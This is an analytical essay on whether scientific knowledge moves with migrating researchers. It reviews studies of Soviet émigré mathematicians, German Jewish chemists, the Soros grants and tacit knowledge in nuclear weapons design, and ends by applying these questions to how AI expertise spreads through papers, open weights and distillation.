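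The arrivals had little or no effect, however, on the field choices of the most productive 5% or so of American mathematicians, measured by papers per year. Young mathematicians who published more than one paper in their first year were especially likely to start in a Soviet-style field. Borjas and Doran's explanation is that the strongest Americans learned enough from the newcomers to offset the competition. The best mathematicians also seem to have changed fields more quickly than others when they did move, which makes it less likely that they stayed because moving was harder for them.

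Most people took longer to switch fields after 1992. The average gap before an American from a Soviet-style field published a first American-style paper rose from 2.3 years to 5.1. For switches in the other direction, it rose from 2.2 years to 3.4. People could have needed the extra time to retrain. The gap could also have led them to switch, if they had struggled to publish in their old field and given up on it.

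The study avoids the problem of counting papers, but Americans may have left fields that were still benefiting from Soviet ideas. If a Soviet theorem had already answered the question an American was working on, it made sense to move to a new problem rather than duplicate the work. The American lost an advantage, but mathematics as a whole may have gained, especially if the move brought useful methods to the new field. Borjas and Doran accept that such benefits might exist without appearing in their data. Their evidence that individuals found the competition hard is therefore much stronger than their evidence that American mathematics was worse off.

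### Problems with the comparison group

Estimates based on overlap use the least exposed Americans to infer what would have happened to everyone if the Soviets had not come. These estimates are wrong if the Soviets' arrival affected the least exposed Americans too. Those Americans published 353 more papers a year than predicted, an excess of nearly 40%.

Mathematicians in the ten most American fields probably did not gain much directly from Soviet ideas, since only 5% of the references in their papers were to papers in Soviet-dominated fields. But they could have gained in other ways, for example if a department that could easily hire a Soviet expert in differential equations had money left to support its statisticians. If the arrivals caused the 353 extra papers, comparing the two groups overstates the harm, because it counts the less exposed group's gain as part of the exposed group's loss.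 If something unrelated raised everyone's output, the harm to exposed mathematicians was larger than the table suggests.

The national totals already include the 353 papers, so they are the same whichever explanation is right. But they rely on predictions of careers up to eight years ahead, and a forecast that was 28% too low for one group could also be badly wrong for another.

Another difficulty is that the similarity index tends to be higher for people who have published a lot. A mathematician with one paper has worked in only one field, so their index is that field's share of Soviet papers, which was never more than about 10%. To score higher, a person has to publish in several fields, and people who do that usually have many papers. The most exposed quarter in the table was therefore predicted to publish more than five times as much as the least exposed quarter.

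People selected for an unusually productive period tend to be less productive afterwards, and people selected for an unproductive one tend to improve. That alone would make the most exposed group fall short of its forecast and the least exposed group exceed it, as they did. It could explain part of the 1,047 missing papers, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

This statistical effect is unlikely to explain all of the results. The correlation index is much less sensitive to how many papers a person has written, and it still shows a loss. The study of changing fields classed people by their first paper alone, so it does not have this problem. The same effect should also appear in every country, yet mathematicians whose work was very similar to Soviet research showed no loss in Japan, which received seven émigrés, or in China, which received none. India is a counterexample,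 with eight émigrés and a loss nearly as large as the American one. The direction of the American result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

### German Jewish chemists in the 1930s

In 1933 the Nazi government removed people it classed as non-Aryan from the civil service, including the universities. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) reports that about 2,400 academics were among the roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés who had fled by 1944. Like the Soviet collapse, the dismissals sent scientists abroad for reasons unrelated to conditions in American science.

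The study covers chemists because chemical inventions are easy to patent, while much of the émigré physicists' work was secret. It compares American patenting from 1920 to 1970 in the émigrés' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the other fields.

This looks like the spillover that was missing in mathematics. But the working-paper version, *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, explains that the émigrés attracted new researchers to their fields and did not make existing inventors more productive. The evidence from mathematics also shows no such gain for existing researchers. The main difference is that young chemists entered the émigrés' fields, while young mathematicians avoided the Soviets'.

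Borjas and Doran suggest two reasons. American academic chemistry was mediocre in the 1930s, so world-class arrivals had a lot to teach, while American mathematics was already excellent in 1990, so its researchers had less to learn from another few hundred experts. Chemists could also work for private companies, which can expand when they see a chance to profit, whereas mathematicians depended largely on universities with a fixed number of posts. Borjas and Doran say they do not know how the Soviet influx would have turned out if private firms had employed most mathematicians.

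The chemists did not enter an easy job market either. They arrived during the Depression, when jobs were scarce and antisemitism was common in American universities. But the patent study follows their fields until 1970, which gave companies and universities decades to grow, while the main forecast for mathematics stops after eight years.

The two studies also measure different things. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly, so companies have a reason to pay for the research behind it, while anyone can use a published theorem. The 31% rise also covers only some fields of chemistry. The researchers who joined the émigrés' fields might otherwise have worked in other branches of chemistry or in other sciences. To the extent that those areas lost researchers, the national gain was smaller than the gain in the émigrés' fields.

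## How much knowledge moves only when people move?

Entry controls, exit controls and plans to treat AI expertise as a proliferation risk all assume that valuable knowledge travels with researchers. Persi Diaconis's experience at Harvard seems to support this, since he learned of the work relevant to his twenty-year-old problem only when a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him about it.

The work already existed, but Diaconis had needed someone who knew about it. A phone call might have been enough, but Moscow's international telephone exchange had about 1,500 circuits at the end of the Soviet period, and only 16 of them went to the United States. Most of the evidence suggests that written knowledge crossed borders with little migration once people were free to communicate, although migrants helped others notice it. Practical know-how is harder to pass on without migrants.

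### Citations to the migrants' old papers

In *Immigration and Ideas*, Ganguli (2015) tested whether Americans used Soviet research more after Russian scientists arrived. She counted how often American papers from 1992 to 2002 cited work that the scientists had published between 1980 and 1990, before any of them moved. She left out citing papers with a Russian coauthor so that migrants could not raise the count by citing themselves.

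One of her methods compares 292 American cities and five scientific fields, year by year. In the 2012 draft of the article, the equation is roughly:

growth in citationsᵢⱼₜ = β × migrantsᵢⱼₜ + γ × citationsᵢⱼₜ₋₁ + city, field and year effects + error

Here migrantsᵢⱼₜ is the number of Russian scientists in field j who arrived in city i in year t. The estimate of β is 0.197, so each additional arrival was associated with citation growth about 20 percentage points higher. The citation count covers all the Soviet papers in the sample, so it can include citations made because a migrant told new colleagues about the work of people still in Moscow.

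The twenty-point figure is based on very small numbers. American papers made at most about 2,500 such citations a year, or fewer than two for each combination of city and field. Migrants may also have chosen cities where interest in Soviet research was already growing, and Ganguli warns that this would exaggerate their effect.

Her other method deals with that problem better. She paired each migrant's paper with a similar paper by a scientist who did not move to the United States. The two papers had the same field and similar ages, numbers of coauthors and earlier American citations. Their authors also had similar careers, including whether they came from Moscow and whether they had worked with a foreign coauthor. She found a match for 1,224 papers, just under half of those the migrants had written, and estimated:

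citations to migrant's paperₜ − citations to matched paperₜ = β × afterₜ + pair and career-age effects + error

The variable afterₜ is 0 before the migrant moved and 1 afterwards. The estimate of β is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.013, so a paper gained about 0.03 American citations a year after its author moved. Across all 2,570 of the migrants' papers in the sample, that would be about 77 extra citations a year in the United States. The gain appeared about two years after the move and faded a few years later.

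The results differ by field, as the draft's estimates show.

| Field | Share of matched pairs | Extra citation growth per migrant, percentage points | Extra citations per paper a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 31% | 30 | 0.050 |
| Chemistry | 18% | 43 | 0.026 |
| Physics and mechanics | 44% | 17 | 0.016 |
| Astronomy and earth sciences | 5% | −8 | 0.074 |
| Mathematics | 3% | −30 | −0.060 |

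The last column covers the five years before and after each move. In that column, only mathematics differs from the life sciences by more than chance could easily explain, and the mathematics result is based on about 37 pairs. For physics, Ganguli suggests that Russian institutes got internet access early, so Americans had less need of migrants to learn about the work there. For mathematics, she suggests that migrants may have passed on the ideas of colleagues who had stayed in Russia. If so, citations to those colleagues' papers should have risen in the cities where mathematicians settled, but the comparison of cities shows the opposite.

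In the published article, the papers most likely to gain were those that already had a high impact and those that American scientists could already get. That would be surprising if migrants mainly brought knowledge that was otherwise unavailable. In a 2014 summary, Ganguli takes this pattern as a sign that immigration matters for passing on tacit knowledge. A migrant can explain why a paper matters and how to use its method, but the explanation helps most when the reader can also get the paper.

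Citations may also be a poor measure of the knowledge migrants brought. An American who learned a technique from a Russian colleague had no reason to cite a 1983 paper available only in Russian, and if the two wrote a paper together, the study excluded it. The small gain in citations is good evidence that migrants drew some attention to their old work, but it probably leaves out much of what they taught.

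### Ideas that arrived without migrants

In mathematics, migration did not clearly increase citations to the migrants' earlier papers, but the share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. That share includes only papers with at least one author at a Soviet address, so it excludes papers that émigrés wrote alone in America.

Some of the increase came from new research, which Soviet scientists could now publish in Western journals. Old papers are a cleaner test because their contents did not change in 1990. Among American citations to papers from 1978 to 1989, the Soviet share rose to about 40% above its previous trend. Communication and emigration became easier at the same time, so this figure alone can't separate their effects.

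In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis looked for the effects of Soviet ideas in a country that had received hardly any Soviet mathematicians. They started from the economist Benjamin Jones's theory of the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, each researcher can master a smaller part of it, so people specialise and work in larger teams. If Soviet mathematics suddenly gave the rest of the world much more to learn, teams should have grown fastest in the fields where the Soviets had been strong.

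Agrawal and colleagues found that research teams grew more after 1990 in the most Soviet fields than in the least Soviet ones. They used Borjas and Doran's ranking of fields and excluded every paper with a Soviet author. In the three most Soviet fields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the twenty years before 1990 to 1.78 in the twenty years after. In the three least Soviet fields, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for differences between fields and years, they estimated the extra growth at about 8%. Authors in the most Soviet fields also became more specialised, and in a sample of papers from leading journals, non-Soviet authors in those fields cited Soviet work more.

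Larger teams could also be a response to tougher competition for jobs. Japan offers a way to tell the two explanations apart, because it had access to Soviet papers but almost no Soviet arrivals. In Japanese journals, teams in the most Soviet fields grew about 7% more than teams in the least Soviet ones. Foreigners had less reason to publish in journals too obscure for the main international ranking, and the effect was at least as large there.

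The result suggests that a country could absorb Soviet ideas without admitting Soviet scientists. Migration may still have mattered, since Japanese mathematicians could have learned Soviet methods from papers that émigrés wrote in America. Soviet papers also competed for journal space everywhere, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that changing labour markets may have played some part. Their main comparison uses only six fields, so something peculiar to one of them could strongly affect the result. The gap in team size took about eight years to become statistically clear and then kept growing for another twelve, which is slow for a sudden release of knowledge.

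Knowledge also moves through books. *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, a 2014 article by Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin, examines about 800,000 translations. After communism collapsed, translations of Western books into the languages of communist countries increased about fivefold and reached Western levels, while translations among the communist languages fell by two-thirds. Translations of science books caught up completely, but those of history and social science books did so only in part. Much of this knowledge moved to the countries that scientists were leaving, and it needed only translators, publishers and interested readers.

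Abramitzky and Sin found that publishers very rarely translated the Eastern bloc's books on the hard sciences into English, though Soviet scientists often saved their best work for books. A mathematician who had read these books in Russian could therefore tell American colleagues about results that had been in print for years.

### Science cut off after 1914

The First World War, unlike the Soviet collapse, closed borders that had been open. Journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited scientists from only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies, so the separation lasted well into the 1920s.

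Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the damage in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, using papers from 160 leading journals. The share of citations that went to recent research from the other side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Most scientists probably did not know what the other side had discovered. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of nationalism, citations to the enemy's prewar research would probably have fallen in the same way, but they did not.

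Scientists who had relied on research from the other side in World War I produced less once the war began. American biochemists had relied heavily on the best of that research, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. More generally, scientists who had depended on foreign research among the most-cited 1% lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on foreign research in the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, the most productive scientists lost far more output than the rest.

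The war itself could have caused some of these losses, but Iaria and colleagues found similar results when they allowed for different trends in each field and camp, and when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also checked obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate than other scientists.

Before 1914 these scientists had kept up with foreign work mainly by reading, writing letters and meeting at conferences, and very few had needed to emigrate. The war disrupted both journals and meetings, so the study cannot show which mattered more. But it shows that a country can lose a lot when these ordinary contacts stop, even if it keeps all its scientists. It is also consistent with Ganguli's finding that political change most affects the circulation of the most important papers.

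### Tacit knowledge and nuclear weapons

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to write down. A bomb has to work as a physical object, and the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that its designers cannot put everything they know on paper. Their article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if governments stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in a sense be uninvented. A later generation could build them again, but would have to rediscover much of what the retired designers had known.

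In a 1970s study of civilian science, the sociologist Harry Collins examined laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who got a laser working had been in contact with people at a laboratory that already had one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi found similar signs in the history of nuclear weapons. The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in the Second World War thought they understood the basic theory and would need a fairly small staff. The laboratory ended up needing thousands of people, who solved many problems involving explosives, metals and electronics by trial and error. Decades later, American weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs could not fully predict how a weapon would behave, so the designers relied on judgment. Newcomers acquired that judgment over years of working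 with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results.

Later bomb programmes had more information than the American one but were no faster. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it took from August 1945 to August 1949 to test a copy. Soviet scientists checked the description with their own calculations and experiments. Britain had even sent scientists to Los Alamos, but after deciding to build a bomb in January 1947, it did not test one until October 1952.

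Critics can explain these delays without appealing to tacit knowledge. Neither country could test a plutonium bomb until it had built reactors and made enough plutonium, and both held their first test within months of getting it. The timing is therefore better evidence of how long it took to produce plutonium than of how long it took to learn to design a bomb. Producing plutonium takes know-how too, but the engineers and technicians who have it far outnumber the designers whom governments usually worry about.

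An American experiment is the best evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Two or three took part, and by 1967 they had a design for a plutonium bomb that experts thought would work. They had some help, since they could describe an experiment and receive a realistic estimate of the result. They also didn't have to build the bomb, the stage at which know-how about materials and machining would have mattered most.

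The need for experienced designers also depends on the type of weapon. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were so confident in it that they did not test it before use. South Africa later built several bombs on the same principle without a full test. A state with enough highly enriched uranium could probably make such a weapon without hiring a foreign designer. It would need much more experience to make a reliable warhead small enough to fit on a missile.

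Some knowledge may not be in documents or in anyone's head. In the 2000s the US government tried to resume making a classified material called Fogbank for one of its warheads. It had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. When engineers followed the old process, the material came out wrong. They eventually found the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original makers had not known the impurity mattered, so rehiring them might not have solved the problem.

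MacKenzie and Spinardi are therefore more convincing about advanced weapons and manufacturing than about whether a competent team could design a crude bomb. An experienced designer can save a new programme years of mistakes, as the barriers that later weapons buyers met also suggest. But keeping experienced designers at home will not stop a determined state that has the materials and enough time to learn by trial and error.

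### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek's success raises the same question about AI. In January 2025 the company released R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models of the time, and many people wondered whether DeepSeek's staff had learned their skills in the United States.

In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had stayed for only about a year. Zegart and Johnston saw this as a warning that the United States can no longer assume that the best researchers will want to come.

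The study shows that a company can build a very strong model with a mostly home-trained staff, but it does not show that American experience was unimportant. One person who had seen a large training run at an American company could have taught dozens of colleagues, yet would count the same as anyone else in a tally of careers. Researchers could also have learned from an American employer inside China, such as Microsoft Research Asia.

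DeepSeek's staff could also build on existing work. They could read American papers, examine American models that anyone could download, and ask other people questions online.

### What papers can carry

Papers can convey a method and the evidence that it works. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Chinese laboratories could use it without hiring any of the eight. Methods have also spread between Chinese companies this way. DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and Moonshot AI used it in its Kimi K2 model.

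Even a short announcement can save a rival a lot of effort. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The Hiroshima bomb had likewise shown other governments that an atomic bomb could work.

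But a paper contains only what its authors know and are willing to share. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. Papers also rarely describe failed experiments, though knowing what not to try can save a company months of work and a lot of computing.

Engineers can write down more of this knowledge than they usually do. When Meta trained a large model called OPT-175B, it published the team's logbook. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Training also became unstable at times, and the logbook records when the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and what they changed. A reader still has to recognise a similar problem on different machines, which probably takes practice.

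### What open weights can carry

When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download them and get almost all of the model's abilities. No researcher has to move, and nobody needs to understand how the developer trained the model.

A team can study a model's released weights and copy its design. DeepSeek's first general language model largely followed the structure of Meta's Llama. But weights do not include the training data or the reasons for the developer's choices. A company that downloads a model can match it the same day without knowing how to train the next one. It has to learn that by experimenting or by hiring people who have already done it.

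### What a rival's outputs can carry

A company can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. If the company can only query the stronger model over the internet, it never sees that model's weights.

DeepSeek tested how well this works by training a smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers written by R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead had the same small model discover how to reason for itself through a long course of reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%, and the training cost more.

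Distillation does not always transfer so much. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People at first rated the copies about as good as ChatGPT, but closer tests showed that the copies had mostly picked up its confident style and were much less accurate. They improved mainly on tasks that their training examples covered. DeepSeek had a stronger starting model and examples that spelled out the reasoning, which may explain much of the difference.

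In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Visa rules and travel bans have no effect on this kind of collection. A developer can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, but hiding the reasoning makes the product less useful to honest customers.

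A rival that relies on distillation still depends on someone else to build the better model. Claude's answers do not contain Anthropic's training code or the results of its failed experiments, and a company cannot learn how to run a cluster of many thousands of chips by training a student model on those answers. Anthropic staff could take this knowledge to a new employer, which would still need enough compute to use it.

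The value of hiring such people therefore depends partly on what their employers publish. As frontier companies publish less, more of what they learn stays with their staff. Rivals then find it harder to catch up by reading and have a stronger reason to recruit.

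## Which did more harm to Soviet science, departures or lost funding?

Lost funding probably did more harm to Soviet science as a whole than departures did, because it pushed far more scientists out of research than emigrated. The departures did not harm most of the Soviet mathematicians who stayed, as we might have expected if some knowledge moves only when people do. Those who lost rivals on their own topics published slightly more afterwards. Mathematicians whose outstanding coauthors left were clearly worse off. The effects of lost funding and emigration are hard to separate completely, since many people emigrated because they could no longer live on their pay.

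### Three ways to lose a colleague

In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran followed the 11,173 Soviet mathematicians who stayed when 1,051 others emigrated. Those who stayed could lose people who worked on the same topics, people at the same institution, or coauthors. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such losses do harm, and Borjas and Doran suspected this was because they had studied different kinds of colleagues.

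For each stayer they calculated how much of each group had left. For topics, the emigration rate was:

rateᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × (émigrés' papers in field j ÷ all Soviet papers in field j)

As before, aᵢⱼ is the share of mathematician i's pre-1990 papers in field j, and the other counts also stop at 1990. If a mathematician wrote half of her papers in a field where future émigrés had produced 20% of Soviet work, and half in a field where they had produced 10%, her rate would be 15%. The rate for an institution is the share of its papers that future émigrés had written, and the rate for coauthors is calculated the same way. Because the rates are based on papers rather than people, the departure of a prolific mathematician raises them more than that of someone who rarely published.

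The median loss rate for topics was 11.7%, and four-fifths of stayers had rates between 7.3% and 20.8%. Losses varied more across institutions. More than a fifth of stayers worked at institutions that lost nobody, while a quarter worked at institutions where émigrés had written over 16.7% of the papers. About one in five stayers lost at least one coauthor.

Borjas and Doran then compared changes in output after 1992, as they had in their American study. The economic crisis hit all the scientists who stayed, so it should not explain why some did better than others.

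### Using Jewish surnames to isolate the cause

Simply comparing scientists whose coauthors emigrated with those whose coauthors stayed is misleading, because emigration was not random. For example, a group of coauthors with good foreign contacts might have received several job offers from abroad, and the members who stayed would probably have done better than other stayers anyway. Borjas and Doran therefore needed departures that were unrelated to the stayers' own prospects.

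Jewish mathematicians had extra reasons to leave. They had faced antisemitism in the Soviet Union, and Israel offered them automatic citizenship. Someone choosing a research topic or a coauthor around 1980 could not have known that Jewish colleagues would soon be free to leave. Borjas and Doran therefore used an instrumental-variable method. They used the share of Jewish peers in each group to predict how many would leave, and estimated the effects from those predicted departures alone.

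No list of Jewish mathematicians existed, so the researchers matched mathematicians' surnames against those of about 8,500 well-known people in an encyclopedia of Russian Jews. This identified 8.6% of the mathematicians as probably Jewish. Of these, 17.4% emigrated, compared with 7.8% of the others. The matching missed many people, since only about 30% of the émigrés who went to Israel had a listed surname. These omissions should mainly make the estimates less precise.

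A more serious problem would arise if Jewish mathematicians had happened to cluster in topics in demand at Western journals. Mathematicians who stayed and worked on those topics would then have published more even if nobody had left. Borjas and Doran repeated the check for changes within fields from their American study, and the results were almost the same.

### What happened to the stayers

Scientists who stayed had published an average of about 0.8 papers a year before 1992. The table shows how that rate changed for each additional ten percentage points of emigration.

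| Who left | Change in papers a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the same topics | +0.056 | 0.029 |
| People at the same institution | +0.043 | 0.037 |
| Coauthors, for all stayers | −0.006 | 0.017 |
| Coauthors, for the 5% of stayers with the best ones | −0.064 | 0.019 |

When scientists working on the same topics left, the output of those who stayed rose by about 7% for every ten percentage points of emigration. This estimate is just under twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the gain is much clearer when Borjas and Doran divide the credit for each paper among its authors. The scientists who stayed also became more likely to publish at least one paper in a given year.

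Emigration made it easier for the specialists who stayed to publish in Russian-language journals, because fewer people were competing for pages. This is the reverse of the crowding out that American mathematicians experienced. But stayers also published more in about forty leading international journals, where they still competed with the émigrés. Borjas and Doran think jobs and research money help explain this. Soviet scientists often waited years for someone to retire from a research post, and emigration suddenly opened posts.

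Losing colleagues at the same institution made the scientists who stayed somewhat more likely to publish something in a given year, but did not clearly change how many papers they published. Losing coauthors made no difference on average.

The exception was the 5% of stayers whose coauthors were the most productive in their fields. They lost about 0.06 papers a year for each 10% of their coauthors who left, which Borjas and Doran put at 8% of output. The 8% seems to be a share of the average stayer's output. This group probably published more than average, in which case they lost a smaller share of their own output.

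These stayers wrote fewer papers with émigrés, and their output of papers without any émigré also fell, by about two-thirds as much. Borjas and Doran suggest that they missed the casual conversations in which mathematicians test new ideas, a way of sharing tacit knowledge. Pairs of coauthors wrote much less together once one of them had emigrated, even though letters and email could have replaced some of these conversations.

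### Professors and students in Nazi Germany

Everyone in the Soviet data had published a paper by 1989, so the results don't cover students who were just starting. Better evidence on students comes from Germany, where the Nazi government dismissed about 18% of mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Göttingen's mathematics department lost more than half of its staff, while some other departments lost nobody.

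In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) compared doctoral students in the two kinds of department. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors, and used the dismissals to estimate how a sudden drop in quality affected students. A drop of one standard deviation made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become a full professor. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, when the average was about 11.

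The professors who kept their posts fared much better. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no sign that physicists, chemists and mathematicians became less productive when colleagues in their departments left, even when those colleagues were very good. A draft of the same study (Waldinger, 2008) found that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a physicist's output by 12.5% and a chemist's by 16.5%, but only if the two had worked together in the previous four years. The published abstract does not mention coauthors, so these figures are less secure than the result for departments.

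Established professors already have research problems, methods and contacts, while doctoral students are still acquiring them, mostly from a supervisor. Almost all the dismissed professors left Germany too quickly to continue supervising. In the Soviet Union, too, losing a senior mathematician could therefore have helped a rival of the same age and harmed a student in the same department.

Such harm can last. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) describes Waldinger's research on German and Austrian universities. Those that lost more Jewish scientists had still not recovered half a century later. Wartime bombing, by contrast, reduced universities' output by only about 5% in 1950, and most of that effect had disappeared by 1961.

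This could suggest that losing people is worse than losing money, but bombing was very different from the Soviet funding collapse. Germany and Austria rebuilt their laboratories after the war and had scientists to work in them. In Russia, funding did not recover for most of a decade, and many scientists gave up waiting for it.

### The Soros grants

The best evidence on what money could do comes from George Soros's emergency grants. In December 1992 he announced that he would spend $100 million over two years on scientists in the former Soviet Union, and his International Science Foundation began by paying $500 each to more than 28,000 of them. The average Russian wage at the time was about $26 a month. Some scientists told Ganguli that they had been earning $7 a month, and others had gone unpaid for long periods. Many spent the grant on living expenses. One chemist wrote to Soros that the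 money would make it possible "to survive at least during a year in science".

The foundation wanted to pay people within months, which left no time for peer review. Instead, it gave the grant to any applicant who had published at least three papers since 1988 in international journals or the leading Soviet ones. Applicants also had to state that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had worked abroad for no more than three months that year, and intended to spend most of 1993 on research, though nobody monitored whether they did.

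Grants are usually hard to evaluate because they go to the best applicants, who would have published more anyway. Soros's rule let Ganguli avoid this problem. Suppose two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992, and one had also published a paper in 1988 and the other in 1987. They are practically identical as scientists, but only the first qualifies, so differences in their later careers should come from the grant. Neither could have timed a paper to qualify, because Soros announced the programme long after 1988.

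Ganguli grouped people by the date of their earliest paper. This made the two groups more alike than if she had compared people with two papers in the qualifying period to people with three, because one extra paper is a large difference when the totals are so small.

Many eligible scientists never applied, and errors in matching names made some ineligible people look like recipients. Crossing the cutoff therefore raised the share of scientists with a grant by only about 13 percentage points. To find the effect of actually receiving one, Ganguli in effect calculated:

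effect of a grant = jump in papers at the cutoff ÷ jump in the share with a grant

In the raw data, scientists just above the cutoff published about 0.4 more papers from 1994 to 1997 than those just below it, and the share with a grant was about 0.15 higher. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives roughly 2.7 extra papers per grant. Adjusting for career length lowers the estimate to 1.9. The figures below come from Ganguli's 2011 draft and may differ somewhat from those in the final article.

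| Outcome | Scientists just below the cutoff | Effect of a grant | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | 0.3 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | 1.4 |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points | 11 |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | 17 |
| Emigrated, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points | 7 |

A scientist just below the cutoff would publish 3.5 papers over the nine years, and a grant added 4.8 to that. In the final 2017 article, Ganguli also reports that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and led some of them to stay in science. By the draft's estimate, each extra paper cost Soros about $100.

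Surprisingly, a single payment still made a difference nine years later. The money may have helped people get through the worst months, after which they had less reason to leave. It may also have given them prestige, or convinced them that more papers would bring more grants. Ganguli tested the method at a false cutoff, where everyone already qualified, and found no jump in publications.

Even so, the evidence that the grants helped is stronger than the evidence that they doubled publications. Few people's grants depended on the cutoff, so the calculation multiplies a small difference in papers, and any error in it, by more than seven. In a simpler comparison of eligible and barely ineligible scientists, whether or not they received a grant, the eligible ones published about 20% more a year. That estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it should be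 smaller than the effect of receiving a grant because many eligible scientists never got one.

### Money that kept people in science and money that helped them leave

Outside Moscow, where $500 bought more and other jobs were scarcer, a grant made scientists 38 percentage points more likely to still be publishing in the mid-1990s. In Moscow, a grant had no clear effect on whether people stayed in science.

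A grant seemed to discourage Muscovites from emigrating. Ganguli estimates that it cut emigration by 32 percentage points among those who kept publishing. An effect that large is hard to believe, since only about 10% of scientists just below the grant cutoff emigrated in the whole sample. Her data also omit anyone who moved abroad and stopped publishing. Across the former Soviet Union, grants could have had no effect on scientists' emigration.

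Soros also gave about 2,000 leading scientists an extra $1,000 each to share among their research teams. Ganguli compared these team leaders with similar scientists whose publication records were slightly weaker. The leaders published about 8% more, but they were also 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. She suggests the money kept them productive long enough to find a job abroad. Their junior coauthors were more likely to stay in science in the mid-1990s, though not later.

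A retention programme can therefore keep people in research even if they emigrate. Both kinds of grant benefited world science, but a government that funded the team grants to prevent emigration would have been disappointed.

### Why the result does not apply to every grant

Ganguli's comparison covers scientists who had only just published enough to qualify. The median scientist in her full sample had four papers in the qualifying period, so many recipients were well above the cutoff. Without Soros's help, some of them would have found other support or moved abroad. The study cannot show how many, because it has no comparison group of similarly strong scientists who were refused the money.

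The result also depends on how scarce money was. Studies in rich countries usually find that a research grant has little effect, partly because people who miss one grant can apply for another. Russian scientists in 1993 had few alternatives, and their training had already been paid for, so a small sum could keep a physicist with twenty years of experience at work. Governments could expect a far smaller return from giving $500, or even a year's salary, to a well-paid AI researcher.

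### Adding up the losses

The two kinds of loss can be roughly compared in mathematics, using the averages that Borjas and Doran report for each group. Each yearly total is a group's average multiplied by the number of people in it, and a joint paper counts once for each author.

| | Émigrés | Stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mathematicians | 1,051 | 11,173 |
| Papers per person, 1982–1991 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
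| Papers per person, 1992–2008 | 28.3 | 7.6 |
| Papers a year by the whole group, 1982–1991 | 1,350 | 7,040 |
| Papers a year by the whole group, 1992–2008 | 1,750 | 5,000 |

Before 1992, the mathematicians who later emigrated wrote about 1,350 papers a year, or 16% of the total, and the country lost that output when they left. The output of those who stayed then fell by even more, about 2,000 papers a year, but lack of money did not cause all of that decline. Some of those who stayed retired or died before 2008, and the data include no younger mathematicians to replace them. Half of those who stayed published no more than one paper from 1992 to 2008.

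In mathematics, then, departures and decline at home may have done similar damage. But mathematicians need little equipment, so a funding collapse should hurt them less than almost any other scientists. A chemist whose institute cannot buy chemicals has to stop experimenting. By the mid-1990s laboratories were short of supplies, and some had only intermittent water and telephone service.

Official figures show that research and development staff across Russian science fell by 55% between 1990 and 1999. If ten people left science for each one who emigrated, as in the estimate that Dezhina and Graham cite, emigration accounts for only about five of those 55 percentage points. The émigrés were more productive than average, so their share of the lost research was larger, but probably not large enough to make emigration the greater harm.

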